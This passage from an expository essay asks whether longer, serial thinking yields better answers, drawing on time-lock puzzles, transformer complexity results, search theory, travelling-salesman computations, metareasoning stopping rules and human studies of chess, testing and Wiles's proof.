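The maker has a shortcut because the remainders of successive powers of 2 divided by *n* repeat every (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1) powers, which is 220 here. The exponent 2^10 is 1,024, and dividing it by 220 leaves 144, so the maker only needs the remainder for 2^144, which is also 71. The shortcut saves almost no work in this example, but the work it takes hardly grows as *t* increases.

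Rivest published a full-size puzzle, LCS35, in 1999. Its *n* had 616 digits, and solving it took 79,685,186,856,218 squarings. Rivest knew the prime factors of *n*, so he needed only a few thousand multiplications. He expected everyone else to need about 35 years, even if they bought a faster computer every year.

Bernard Fabrot, a Belgian programmer, found the answer in April 2019 after running one core of an ordinary desktop processor for about three and a half years, at about 720,000 squarings per second. A group led by Simon Peffers finished a few weeks later, after about two months of computing. The group used special hardware that did many of the small multiplications within each squaring at the same time. This made each squaring faster, but the group still had to do all 80 trillion squarings in order.

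LCS35 is probably the clearest case of an answer that people reached by long computation and could not have reached by a short one with the knowledge they had. Its difficulty assumes that repeated squaring has no fast parallel method and that *n* is hard to factor, and neither has been proved. A solver who found the factors, about 1,000 bits of information, could have used Rivest's shortcut and avoided years of computation.

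In his post, Bennett calls an object "ambitious" if it sets off a long computation but contains no evidence that the computation has taken place. The puzzle's two numbers, *n* and *t*, fit this description. In his terms, the answer is deep relative to the puzzle, since getting quickly from the puzzle to the answer seems to require a lot of extra information, such as much of a prime factor. By itself, however, the answer looks like a random number and is probably shallow, so someone who saw only the answer would have no reason to think it had taken years to compute.

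### Answering at once and writing out the steps

Most language models are transformers, neural networks in which each layer processes all the words of the input at once. The number of layers is fixed, so a longer question adds work to each layer but does not lengthen the chain of dependent steps in one pass.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that a transformer that answers in one pass, using numbers of limited precision, can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Circuits can solve these problems with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows only polynomially with the length of the input. Some of the gates may output 1 when most of their inputs are 1. Such circuits can multiply long numbers and sort lists, but most experts believe these circuits cannot evaluate an arbitrary chain of logic gates.

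A transformer that writes out intermediate steps escapes this limit, because it reads what it has written before producing each new token. It can write down the output of the first gate, as the clerk in Turing's example does on paper, then use that result to work out the second, and so on through the circuit. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) that a transformer can in this way evaluate a circuit with about as many gates as it writes tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in the same year that if the number of tokens can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in a number of steps that grows the same way.

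These proofs show what some transformer could do with the right internal settings. Training may never find those settings, and the tokens help only if they contain results that later steps use. The limit on quick answers is also conditional, because nobody has proved that evaluating circuits, or any of Liu and colleagues' other examples, is inherently serial. They call it provable that one-pass transformers cannot solve inherently serial problems in general, but that is true by definition.

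Taking more steps does not always produce a longer chain of useful steps. Liu and colleagues prove this for diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove a little at a time to create an image. If the network that removes the noise is confined to TC⁰, so is the whole process, even with infinitely many steps. The steps bring the output closer to a fixed target, and after a certain number, further steps make almost no difference. The proof does not cover poorly trained networks, or problems whose answers become more complicated as the question grows. Some human thinking may have the same weakness, as when a writer spends months polishing a paragraph without using it to reach a new idea.

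### One long line of thought or many short ones

Mathematicians can define a serial problem exactly, but it is much less clear how often real discoveries depend on earlier ones. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) argues that they often do. He describes time as a resource that lets events happen one after another, and calls this "serial causal depth". Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine, or the transistor before somebody had discovered electricity. He also observes that the chip maker Intel could afford twice as many researchers but doesn't hire them, presumably because its most valuable future discoveries will build on ones it hasn't made yet. If those discoveries were all one step away, twice as many researchers could find them in about half the time.

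Computers can perform a very large number of operations in sequence. Yudkowsky calculates that if humans had talked without a break for 150,000 years, with one remark every five seconds, they would have made about 10^12 remarks in sequence. A computer processor from 2013 could perform about 10^14 sequential operations in a day, though he admits that each operation is much simpler than a remark.

Yudkowsky's best-known example of the weakness of crowds is a chess game that Garry Kasparov played over the internet in 1999 against "The World". More than 50,000 people took part, about 5,000 of them voted on a typical move, and several strong young players advised them. The crowd played far better than its best members could have played alone, but Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. Yudkowsky points out that one brain with about 10^14 neural connections had beaten a group with about 10^18.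 He later added that Kasparov had been reading the crowd's online discussions, and said this substantially weakened the evidence.

A more basic problem with using the game as evidence for serial thought is that both sides played for the same four months. Kasparov's advantages were that he was a better player than any of his opponents and that his ideas were all in one head. Yudkowsky explains that no member of the crowd could analyse a position and copy their state of mind to a hundred others, who might each explore a variation. They had to describe their thinking in words. Minds that could copy their thoughts and skills to each other exactly would not have this difficulty.

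Yudkowsky also claims that science benefits more from an extra decade than from extra scientists. In his judgement, the world changed no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, although the number of scientists had grown enormously. He admits that he has only a distant grasp of most of the fields. If he is right, long chains of dependent discoveries would explain the pattern, but so would several other things. The remaining problems may have become harder about as fast as universities hired people. New theories may have to wait for older opponents to retire. Organisations may let only a few people do important work. Yudkowsky finds the last two explanations the most plausible, and he notes that they would not necessarily apply to minds in general.

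Yudkowsky's Intel example is also ambiguous. Carl Shulman, who commented on a draft, suggested that Intel might be waiting for outsiders to make discoveries that it can use without paying for them. An extra decade also brings new instruments, new data and ten more years of everyone's work, as well as a longer chain of thought. It may even contain surprisingly little serial thought. Yudkowsky had changed his mind about the importance of raw computing speed in the 16 years before he wrote the paper, and he guessed that the thinking responsible would take about 20 days if done in one sequence.

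## How much does each extra hour of thinking add?

Even a mind that can carry out trillions of steps in sequence has to know which steps to take. For most hard problems, it has to find them by searching the set of all candidate answers or plans, called the search space, and most candidates lead nowhere. The first hour of such a search usually adds far more than the hundredth.

### A million times more work, four more moves

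Suppose somebody plans ahead and has *b* options at each step. There are *b* plans of one step, *b*² plans of two steps and *b*^*d* plans of *d* steps. A thinker who examines all of them and has time for *T* steps of work can therefore look ahead to a depth of about

*d* = log *T* ÷ log *b*.

Multiplying *T* by a million adds log 1,000,000 ÷ log *b* levels, however deep the search already goes.

| Options at each step | Example | Levels added by a million times more work |
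|---|---|---|
| 35 | a typical chess position | about 4 |
| 6 | the same position with ideal pruning | about 8 |
| 2 | a series of yes-or-no choices | about 20 |

The second row describes alpha-beta search, which chess programs relied on for decades. Once the program finds a reply that refutes a move, it ignores the other replies to that move. At best, it examines only about the square root of the number of positions in the full tree, as if each position had six options instead of 35. This doubles the depth a program can reach, but each further level still takes six times as much work as the one before.

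When IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by 3.5 to 2.5 in 1997, it evaluated about 200 million positions per second, while Kasparov considered perhaps three. An advantage of that size is enough to search about five moves deeper if each position has 35 options, or ten moves deeper if each has six, counting each player's moves separately. Kasparov almost made up for it by knowing which positions were worth considering and judging them well.

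If every extra level improves a plan by the same amount, the returns to thinking are logarithmic, meaning each doubling of the work adds the same improvement. The second year of thought then adds as much as years six to ten combined, and the tenth year adds about 15 per cent as much as the second.

### Keeping the best of many attempts

Instead of looking further ahead, a thinker can produce many separate proposals and keep the best. Suppose that the quality of the proposals follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that the thinker always recognises the best one. Let *M* be the quality of the best of *k* proposals, in standard deviations above the average, and write E for an expected value. For any positive number *t*,

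e^(*t* E[*M*]) ≤ E[e^(*tM*)] ≤ *k* e^(*t*²/2).

The first inequality holds because the exponential curve bends upwards, so the exponential of an average is never more than the average of the exponentials. For the second, e^(*tM*) is the largest of *k* positive terms, one for each proposal, so it can't exceed their sum. Each term has an expected value of e^(*t*²/2) under a normal distribution. Taking logarithms and dividing by *t* gives

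E[*M*] ≤ (ln *k*)/*t* + *t*/2.

The right-hand side is smallest when *t* is √(2 ln *k*), so the expected best is at most √(2 ln *k*). This bound grows more slowly than ln *k*.

The true values are a little below the limit. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) gives an expected gap of 5.015 standard deviations between the highest and lowest of 100 normal draws. The normal curve is symmetrical, so the highest should be about 2.5 standard deviations above average. For a million draws, the formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* puts the highest about 4.9 standard deviations above average.

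Suppose a novelist writes one opening line a minute, and a typical line deserves 50 marks out of 100, with a standard deviation of 10. The best of 100 lines would get about 75 marks and take less than two hours. The best of a million would get about 99 and take more than eight years of full-time work. Those extra years would add about 24 marks, slightly less than the 25 gained in the first 100 minutes.

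A real novelist would probably revise a promising line instead of starting again each time. The returns then depend on how quickly the improvements shrink. If the second revision adds half as much as the first, the third adds a third as much as the first, and so on, the total again grows logarithmically, reaching 5.2 times the first improvement after 100 revisions and 14.4 times after a million. If each revision adds half as much as the previous one, the total never reaches twice the first improvement. But if every revision adds the same amount, the tenth year of revising adds as much as the first.

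The limit on the best of many attempts also depends on assuming that quality follows a bell curve, which makes extremely good proposals very rare. Under a Pareto distribution, which has a much heavier tail, the chance that a proposal's quality exceeds *x* falls only as a fixed power of *x*. If it falls as 1/*x*², the best of *k* proposals improves roughly as the square root of *k*. Going from 100 proposals to a million would then make the best one about 100 times as good, whereas under the bell curve it only rises from 2.5 to 4.9 standard deviations above average. To benefit, the thinker needs a reliable evaluator, which is whatever they use to judge which proposal is better, because a brilliant proposal doesn't help if they fail to recognise it.

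Combining ideas may help even without heavy tails. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones (2021) notes that new ideas are often combinations of old ones. Earlier work had used heavy-tailed Pareto distributions to explain how an economy can keep growing exponentially. Jones proves that ordinary thin-tailed distributions are enough if the number of draws grows as fast as the number of combinations. With *n* ingredients there are 2^*n* recipes, so each new ingredient doubles the total. This ensures that better ideas exist, but a lone thinker still has to find them, and 40 ingredients already make about a trillion recipes.

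### Problems that look hopeless

The travelling salesman problem, which Deutsch mentioned to Patel, shows how quickly a search can grow. For *n* cities there are (*n* − 1)!/2 possible round trips, where the exclamation mark means multiplying all the whole numbers up to *n* − 1. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* quotes a *Washington Post* claim that a laptop would need 1,000 years to find the best route between 22 cities. That is about right if the laptop checks every route one by one, at 800 million routes per second. A computer that did a million times more work in the same 1,000 years could find the best route between 26 cities.

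Computer scientists call a problem intractable when the work needed to solve it grows exponentially or faster with its size. They have proved that a fast method for every case of the travelling salesman problem could be used to quickly solve any problem whose answers are easy to check. Most expect that no such method exists.

Mathematicians nevertheless solve enormous cases. The University of Waterloo's *More Tours of South Korea* reports that a desktop computer took 0.88 seconds to find the shortest walk around 383 mountain peaks. Between December 2024 and March 2025, a team at Waterloo and Roskilde University found the shortest walk to 81,998 South Korean bars and proved that, given the walking times in their data, no route is even one second faster. The number of possible routes between the bars is roughly a 2 followed by 367,308 zeros.

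They did it by ruling out vast numbers of routes at once. The program starts with an easier problem, in which the salesman may take half of one road and half of another. The fractions at each stop must add up to two, for one arrival and one departure. Every real route satisfies this rule, so the best fractional solution is never longer than the shortest real route. The program then adds rules that all real routes obey but the current fractional solution breaks. Each time, the length of the best fractional solution tends to rise, until it matches the best real route found so far or the program runs out of useful rules.

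In the University of Waterloo's *konbini40426 Computation*, the minimum for a walking route through 40,426 Japanese convenience stores had come within 4,147 seconds of the best known route, which takes about 412 days. The fractions of roads leading in or out of one group of stops added up to 2.8. A real route has to cross the edge of a group an even number of times, so the program considered two cases, one with two crossings and one with at least four. This single split reduced the gap to 1,526 seconds. The run that solved the problem considered 113,651 cases, a tiny fraction of the number of possible routes.

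The Danish computer scientist Keld Helsgaun found the shortest walking route within 16 hours of receiving the data. Proving that it was the shortest took about two more months, and the whole project used the equivalent of roughly 43 years of computing on a single processor core. The extra computation made the mathematicians certain of the answer but didn't improve it, so anyone who needed only the route could have stopped on the first day.

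With still larger problems, people settle for an approximate answer. The University of Waterloo's *World TSP* tracks the best known route through 1,904,711 places around the world. Researchers shortened it by about 2,480 kilometres between June 2003 and November 2008, and by about another 190 kilometres over the next 17 years, with newer computers and programs. The current record, set in October 2025, is 7.5 million kilometres long, 44 metres shorter than the previous one. It is at most 0.0471 per cent longer than the shortest possible route, so further work can shorten it very little.

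Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* uses examples like these to argue against the claim that computational complexity keeps any mind from becoming much more capable than ours. Proofs that a problem is intractable usually concern methods that give the exact answer in every case, including the worst. People often need only a good answer in a typical case, or can use a specialised method that relies on what they know about the data. They can also change the problem, for example by putting barcodes on a warehouse floor so that a robot that struggles to recognise its surroundings can do well.

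Gwern is right that a proof about worst cases tells us little about how capable a mind can become, but the essay doesn't show that every important problem has a way round its worst case. Rivest chose repeated squaring for his time-lock puzzle because he knew of no shortcut for anyone without the secret primes, and an approximate answer to the puzzle would unlock nothing. Someone starting on an unsolved problem usually can't tell whether it is more like the bars in South Korea or more like the puzzle.

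### When the next hour is worth as much as the last

Returns are much better if a thinker can solve a problem piece by piece. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the artificial intelligence pioneer Herbert Simon (1962) imagined a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A burglar who tries combinations blindly needs about 5 × 10^19 attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to 500. At one attempt per second, that takes a little over eight minutes instead of 1.6 trillion years. An extra dial would make the blind search 100 times longer but add only about 50 seconds to the search on the faulty safe, where each hour of work therefore achieves as much as the one before.

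Both safes have ten separate dials, and the clicks make the difference because they let the burglar check each dial without knowing the others. Mathematical proofs offer a partial version of this. A mathematician can check that each new step follows from the earlier ones, which avoids building on a mistake. But many valid steps don't lead towards the theorem, and the mathematician may only find this out much later.

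Thinkers can also make discoveries that shorten later searches. Suppose a proof has 20 steps, with ten options at each, so there are 10^20 possible sequences. Now suppose a mathematician first proves a lemma, a smaller result that can replace five of these steps wherever they occur, and the whole proof is four uses of it. With the lemma as an eleventh option, the proof is four steps long and there are only 11^4, or 14,641, possible sequences. Finding the lemma means searching up to 100,000 sequences of five steps, so the two searches together involve fewer than 115,000 sequences, provided the mathematician recognises that the lemma is worth keeping.

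Progress of this kind can look very uneven. Somebody might spend a year looking for the lemma without visible results and then finish the proof in a week. A graph of their results would make the last week look far more productive than the year, even though it depended on the earlier work. Even the record for the world tour improved unevenly. It fell by only 7.6 kilometres between October 2011 and June 2020. Then in February 2021 Xavier Clarist found a better route, and four days later Helsgaun used it as the starting point for a much better one. The two improvements together cut 14.6 kilometres.

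A thinker can avoid diminishing returns for as long as it keeps discovering concepts that each make the next search easier by as much as the remaining problems have become harder. A single new concept only postpones the slowdown, because the search through combinations that use it will also grow exponentially.

### How the choice of scale affects the result

Whether returns diminish also depends on what we measure. Suppose one player picks a whole number from 1 to 1,048,576 and another has 20 yes-or-no questions to find it. Each well-chosen question halves the number of candidates. The first eliminates 524,288 of them and the last eliminates one, so returns seem to fall sharply. But each question also provides exactly one bit of information, so by that measure returns are constant. If the guesser wins a prize only for naming the right number, returns increase. The first question raises the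 chance of a correct guess from about one in a million to two in a million, and the last raises it from a half to certainty.

The philosopher Toby Ord discusses this difficulty for AI in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). Researchers had found that language models improve smoothly as developers use more computation to train them. Ord points out that the usual graphs make this look more impressive than it is because both axes are logarithmic. In one graph, halving a model's error from 6 to 3 takes a million times more computation. If accuracy is defined as one divided by the error, computation must increase as the twentieth power of accuracy. He describes the graphs as evidence of "poor but predictable scaling". He makes the same complaint about test-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering. OpenAI's graph for its o1 model showed accuracy on mathematics problems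 rising in a straight line against the logarithm of this computation.

But there are other reasonable measures of accuracy besides one divided by the error. The error in these graphs is a logarithm. A model with an error of 6 gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 400 (as a geometric mean), and one with an error of 3 gives it about 1 in 20. Accuracy has doubled by Ord's measure, but the probability has risen twentyfold. The probability of a whole ten-token passage has risen about ten trillion times, though none of these figures measures how useful the model is.

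Ord accepts that practical value may grow much faster than the technical measures. Each of OpenAI's models from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about 70 times as much computation as its predecessor, and people could easily see the improvement. If a slightly more accurate system can do a job that its predecessor couldn't, even an exponential increase in computation may be worthwhile, but nobody can sustain that increase indefinitely.

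Competition can also turn small advantages into large ones. Gwern calculates that the best chess program of 2016 would have scored about 94 per cent in single games against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. If we treat this as its chance of winning each game, it would have won about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. Scores can also understate improvements. In the forum discussion *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, Adam Hair tested a chess program against a copy that could examine twice as many positions. Each doubling added fewer rating points than the last, but the decline was much smaller when he left out drawn games. Strong players draw more often, so part of the apparent decline came from the rating system.

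Returns still diminish in these examples. The novelist's last eight years would add only 24 marks, and readers might not notice the difference. A thinker has to decide whether a better answer is worth the time it takes to find.

### When should a thinker stop?

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned this comparison into a rule. *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1989) treats each step of thought as a decision, just like an action in the world. The value of a computation is how much it is expected to improve the final decision, minus its cost. Under the procedure in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 2013), a program should keep taking the computational step with the highest net value until no step has a positive net value, then make the best move it has found.

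A step that cannot change the decision has no value under this rule, however much the thinker learns from it. Russell tested the idea on the board game Othello. His program examined about 76,000 positions, while an alpha-beta search that looked six moves ahead examined 4.6 million, about 60 times as many. His program won six of their eight games, but eight games are too few to show which program was stronger.

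The rule is easy to apply when returns are logarithmic. If *t* hours of thought are worth *a* ln *t*, one more hour is worth about *a*/*t*. If an hour spent on something else is worth *c*, the thinker should stop after about *a*/*c* hours. They should therefore think ten times as long if the problem matters ten times as much, or if their time is worth a tenth as much elsewhere. A mind with nothing else to do could reasonably continue long after a busy one had stopped.

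A decision can also justify only a limited amount of thinking on average. Suppose a researcher has to choose between a safe project worth 50 points and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 20 or 70. The risky project is worth 45 on average, so without further thought the researcher should choose the safe one. If they could find out the truth first, they would get 70 half the time and 50 otherwise, an average of 60. Perfect information is therefore worth 10 points. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, prove that the best policy takes no more steps on average than the value of perfect information divided by the points each step subtracts. If an hour of thought subtracts half a point, the researcher should expect to spend at most 20 hours on the choice.

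The researcher may still spend more hours. Evidence for and against the risky project can keep cancelling out, leaving them as uncertain as they were at the start. The hours already spent can't be recovered, so another hour is then worth as much as the first. Hay and colleagues give an example in which the best policy has no maximum number of steps, although it is extremely unlikely to take very many.

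Judging one step at a time can also make a thinker give up too soon. Suppose one encouraging result would raise the researcher's estimate of the risky project from 45 to 48, and a second would raise it to 52. The first result can't change the decision by itself, so a researcher who considers only the next step sees no reason to look for it. Russell and Wefald valued each step as if it were the last, which worked well in Othello, but they admitted it was "untenable in general". Hay and colleagues prove that whenever this short-sighted rule favours another step, so does the best policy, but the best policy can also favour another step when the rule doesn't.

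The difference matters most for long projects. On almost any day of a proof that takes five years, the day's work would be worthless if the mathematician stopped that evening. To decide whether to go on, the mathematician has to estimate the value of months or years of further work taken together. If nobody has solved the problem before, the mathematician may have very little to base that estimate on.

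## Do people reach better answers when they think for longer?

Psychologists have measured the effects of extra thinking time mostly over seconds and minutes, where the benefit is easy to find. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, reviews evidence that insects, rodents and primates all tend to make more mistakes when they decide faster. In an experiment from *Humans Optimize Decision-Making by Delaying Decision Onset*, 13 people did a visual task involving motion. When told to prioritise speed, they answered in 498 milliseconds on average and got 10 per cent wrong. When told to prioritise accuracy, they took 593 milliseconds and got 2 per cent wrong.

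*Brain and Behavior in Decision-Making* sets out the usual explanation. People accumulate evidence for each option and choose the first one whose evidence reaches a threshold. A higher threshold makes them slower but less often wrong.

The standard mathematical version, for a choice between two answers, is the drift-diffusion model. Evidence drifts towards the right answer at an average rate *v*, while random noise of strength *s* pushes it both ways. The person answers when the total reaches *a* (the right answer) or −*a* (the wrong one). The chance of a right answer is

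*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2*va*/*s*²)),

and the average decision takes (*a*/*v*) × (2*P* − 1) seconds. Going from 90 to 99 per cent correct then takes about 2.6 times as long, and going from 99 to 99.9 per cent takes only about half as long again.

According to this formula, a person who thinks for long enough can get as close to 100 per cent accuracy as they like. In practice, accuracy often levels off below that, because more time cancels out random noise but does not improve poor evidence. Suppose somebody's memory points to the right answer on 80 per cent of two-choice questions, contains nothing relevant on 10 per cent, and is misleading on the other 10 per cent. With unlimited time, they will get all of the first group right, half of the second by guessing, and none of the third, so their accuracy cannot exceed 85 per cent.

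### Taking longer over hard problems

Harder problems require many decisions that depend on each other. Schirner, Deco and Ritter (2023), in *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing*, analysed the results of 1,176 young adults on a test of 24 increasingly difficult pattern puzzles with no time limit. People with higher intelligence scores solved the first eight puzzles faster than others but took longer to solve the remaining 16. The test ended after five wrong answers in a row, so high scorers reached more of the hard puzzles, which would have raised their average times anyway. The researchers ruled this out as the explanation by comparing times on each puzzle separately.

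They suggest that people solve a hard puzzle by working out smaller problems and holding the results in memory, and that people who decide before finishing those steps jump to conclusions. To explore how a brain might delay a decision, they simulated the brains of 650 participants, each divided into 379 regions. They adjusted the balance of excitation and inhibition between regions until the simulated activity matched that person's brain scans. Then they connected each simulation to a small decision circuit, in which two groups of cells, one for each answer, suppress each other until one wins. When the circuit's inputs were weaker and more synchronised, it took longer to decide, so it integrated more evidence and chose correctly more often. The simulations of people with higher puzzle scores tended to be slower and more accurate.

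But the link to real brains is weak. Across individuals, the correlation between average brain connectivity and the time taken to solve puzzles was only 0.13, and connectivity had almost no correlation with general intelligence. People with higher connectivity were also slower on the easy puzzles, while high scorers were faster on them, so connectivity can't explain the whole pattern. Schirner and colleagues acknowledge that many other mechanisms could fit their data. Their results don't show that low scorers would have done better if they had taken longer. High scorers may have taken longer because they still had promising ideas to work through.

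### Tests with and without a time limit

Earlier studies reviewed in *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?* (Gonthier, 2023) suggest that people's timed and untimed scores correlate strongly, so removing the time limit from an intelligence test changes their rankings little. If time could replace ability, slower people would catch up without the limit, and the rankings would change a lot.

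Gonthier also gave 295 students 18 of Raven's matrices, a widely used set of pattern puzzles. He randomly assigned each student 10 minutes, 20 minutes or unlimited time. The students with unlimited time scored 0.59 standard deviations higher than those with 10 minutes, so the average untimed student did better than about 72 per cent of the 10-minute group. Few students in the 10-minute group ran out of time, since 84 of the 99 attempted every puzzle.

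Some of this difference came from pressure rather than a lack of thinking time. Almost anyone can finish the test in 20 minutes, and the students with that limit used only 10.1 minutes on average, compared with 11.9 for the untimed group. The timed students still scored 0.35 standard deviations lower. They were less accurate even when they spent as long on a puzzle as untimed students did, and they were less confident in their answers.

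Extra time also seemed to bring diminishing returns. The time limit mainly reduced the time students spent on the hardest puzzles, but their accuracy fell no more on these than on the easy ones. Even with unlimited time, students solved only about a third of the puzzles in the last part of the test.

Extra minutes therefore seem to help both strong and weak students without changing their ranking much. But the untimed students chose when to stop, and the slowest took 30 minutes, so we can't infer from the experiment what a low scorer would achieve after a month of work on the same puzzles.

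### What extra minutes are worth in chess

Chess is useful for studying longer thought because computer programs far stronger than any human can judge every move, but comparing quick moves with slow ones can be misleading. Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2022), in *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, examined 80,359 moves by professional players. For each extra minute a player spent on a move, the chance that it was the best one was about 2.3 percentage points lower. After the researchers adjusted for the time left on the clock and the difficulty of the position, the difference was still 1.6 points. Players move quickly when one move clearly stands out and think for longer when they are unsure, and no measure of difficulty fully captures how unsure they are, so these figures don't show that thinking makes players worse.

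A better method is to compare games whose rules allow different amounts of time. Chabris and Hearst (2003) did this for top grandmasters, counting a move as a blunder if it was at least 1.5 pawns worse than the computer's choice. Gobet, in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, reports that the players averaged about three minutes per move in the slow games and less than 30 seconds in the rapid ones. Vidulich and Tsang (2026), in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, counted both small and large mistakes in 104 pairs of games by 20 grandmasters. Each pair consisted of a slow game and a blitz game between the same two opponents, and the blitz games averaged 7.5 seconds per move.

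| Measure | With less time | With three minutes per move | Reduction per doubling of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunders per 1,000 moves (Chabris and Hearst, 30 seconds) | 6.85 | 5.02 | 11% |
| Share of moves with a mistake (Vidulich and Tsang, 7.5 seconds) | 27% | 20% | 6% |
| Average loss per move, in pawns (Vidulich and Tsang, 7.5 seconds) | 0.38 | 0.20 | 13% |

The last column assumes that each doubling of time reduces errors by the same percentage. The figure for Chabris and Hearst's study would be 18 per cent if the rapid games allowed about a minute per move, as Vidulich and Tsang say they did.

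Researchers disagree about whether these effects are large. Gobet argues that if grandmasters relied mainly on calculating ahead, cutting their time to a sixth should have increased their blunders by more than 36 per cent. He thinks they mostly recognise patterns. Vidulich and Tsang answer this kind of argument by noting that the average loss nearly doubled in blitz, so even the best players need to deliberate. Both can be right if a grandmaster usually finds a good move within seconds and uses the remaining time to correct some of the cases where the first choice was bad.

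Players still face different positions at different speeds. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) avoids this problem by using programs that imitate human players. In positions where people were badly short of time, a program with no information about the clock played about 0.15 pawns per move better than they did. A program that took the clock into account came within 0.014 pawns of the human level. When the researchers set its clock to a comfortable amount of time in 183,426 of the same positions, it blundered less often. This is good evidence that time pressure causes some of the mistakes, although the players were simulated.

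### Who gains most from extra time?

Both strong and weak chess players gain from thinking for a few minutes. In *The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts' superior tactical decision-making* (2012), Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues asked players to think aloud for up to five minutes about positions with a clear best move. On average, their final moves were better than the first ones they mentioned. Vidulich and Tsang report that the stronger players kept their first move in 73 per cent of easy positions but only 22 per cent of difficult ones. For the weaker players, the figures were 50 and 25 per cent.

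In *Intuition in chess* (2023), Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues object that players in such experiments often study the position for a couple of minutes before they mention any move, so the first move may already reflect some deliberation. In their experiment, 63 players saw each position for only five seconds and then judged who was winning. Differences in skill still explained 44 per cent of the variation in their errors, so a large part of a strong player's advantage is present almost immediately.

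Extra time seems to increase stronger players' advantage. Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007) found in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill* that differences in skill predicted the results of online games and world championship matches less well when both players had less time. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) finds that in games from an internet chess server, having more time left reduced blunders proportionally more for higher-rated players. Extra time helped less in positions with many possible blunders, and a slightly more dangerous position raised the blunder rate more than a lot of extra time lowered it.

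Better players are also somewhat better at spending their time where thinking helps most. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues, 2025) analysed 12.5 million games. For each position, a chess program calculated how much a deep search would improve the chance of winning compared with a very shallow one. In ten-minute games, players thought about 6.7 seconds longer when the improvement was 40 percentage points than when it was zero. The relationship was modestly stronger among higher-rated players. Thinking longer when it helps more is roughly what Russell and Wefald's rule recommends, though the study did not measure how many mistakes players avoid this way.

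None of these studies tests whether a weak player with plenty of time can match a strong player with very little. According to Gobet, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot said that the world chess champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after 15 minutes, which is 180 times as long. De Groot was describing particular players, and the amateur might have caught up after a week.

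### Breaks of several hours

People often find the answer to a hard problem when they return to it after a break, which psychologists call incubation. *Incubation and interactivity in insight problem solving* describes an experiment by Silveira, who interrupted people as they tried to join pieces of chain into a necklace without exceeding a budget. Some resumed after a short questionnaire, and others after a four-hour break. People who take a break from this puzzle are more likely to solve it.

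Taking a break from a problem does help, but the effect is fairly small. In a meta-analysis of 117 studies by Sio and Ormerod, which *Incubation and Intuition in Creative Problem Solving* summarises, breaks improved performance by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, so the average person who took a break did better than about 61 per cent of those who didn't. Breaks helped most when people spent them on an undemanding task, and less when they did something demanding or nothing at all. Sleeping during the break may not help any further. In *Sleep Does Not Promote Solving Classical Insight Problems and Magic Tricks*, 21 per cent of the people who slept then solved a puzzle about eight coins, compared with 42 per cent of those who stayed awake, though each group had only about 20 people.

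It is unclear whether incubation involves extra thinking. *The Eyes as a Mirror of the Unconscious* argues that the mind continues an analytic search outside awareness. *Creativity* points out that people may just relax or forget a wrong approach. If so, the break gives them a fresh start without adding steps to their reasoning, and a longer break wouldn't let them solve problems that need a longer chain of thought.

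### Eight years on Fermat's Last Theorem

The best-known example of thinking for years is Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Pierre de Fermat wrote in about 1637 that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* if *n* is a whole number greater than 2. In 1986, Ken Ribet proved that the theorem would follow from a conjecture about elliptic curves, a type of equation that Wiles had studied for his doctorate. Wiles then worked on the conjecture for seven years, mostly in secret, and announced a proof in June 1993.

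Other mathematicians soon found a gap in Wiles's proof. He spent another year trying to repair it, much of that time with his former student Richard Taylor. In September 1994, while trying to understand exactly why one of his methods had failed, he realised that the failure showed him how to make an approach work that he had abandoned about three years earlier. The final proof, in two papers, took up about 130 pages.

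Wiles could hardly have found his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in an afternoon with what he knew in 1986. The last step depended on detailed knowledge of a failed method, which he gained only by working on it for a long time. In this respect, his work resembles a long serial computation, in which later steps depend on the results of earlier ones.

But Wiles had more than time to think during those eight years. He learned new mathematics and used results that others published while he was working, including a method by Matthias Flach that built on work by Victor Kolyvagin. With only the mathematics of 1986, he would have had to discover these results himself. Taylor also helped him with the last step, so it is hard to attribute that step to one person's thinking time.

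We can also learn little from a single success about how often such efforts succeed. Mathematicians who spend seven years on a problem and fail rarely publish an account of it, so we don't know how many people as capable as Wiles have failed this way. Failed attempts at Fermat's theorem were certainly common. A German prize announced in 1908 attracted 621 incorrect proofs in its first year, though most came from amateurs. We can't rerun Wiles's life to see whether he would find the proof after four years, or whether a slightly different start would leave him stuck after 20.

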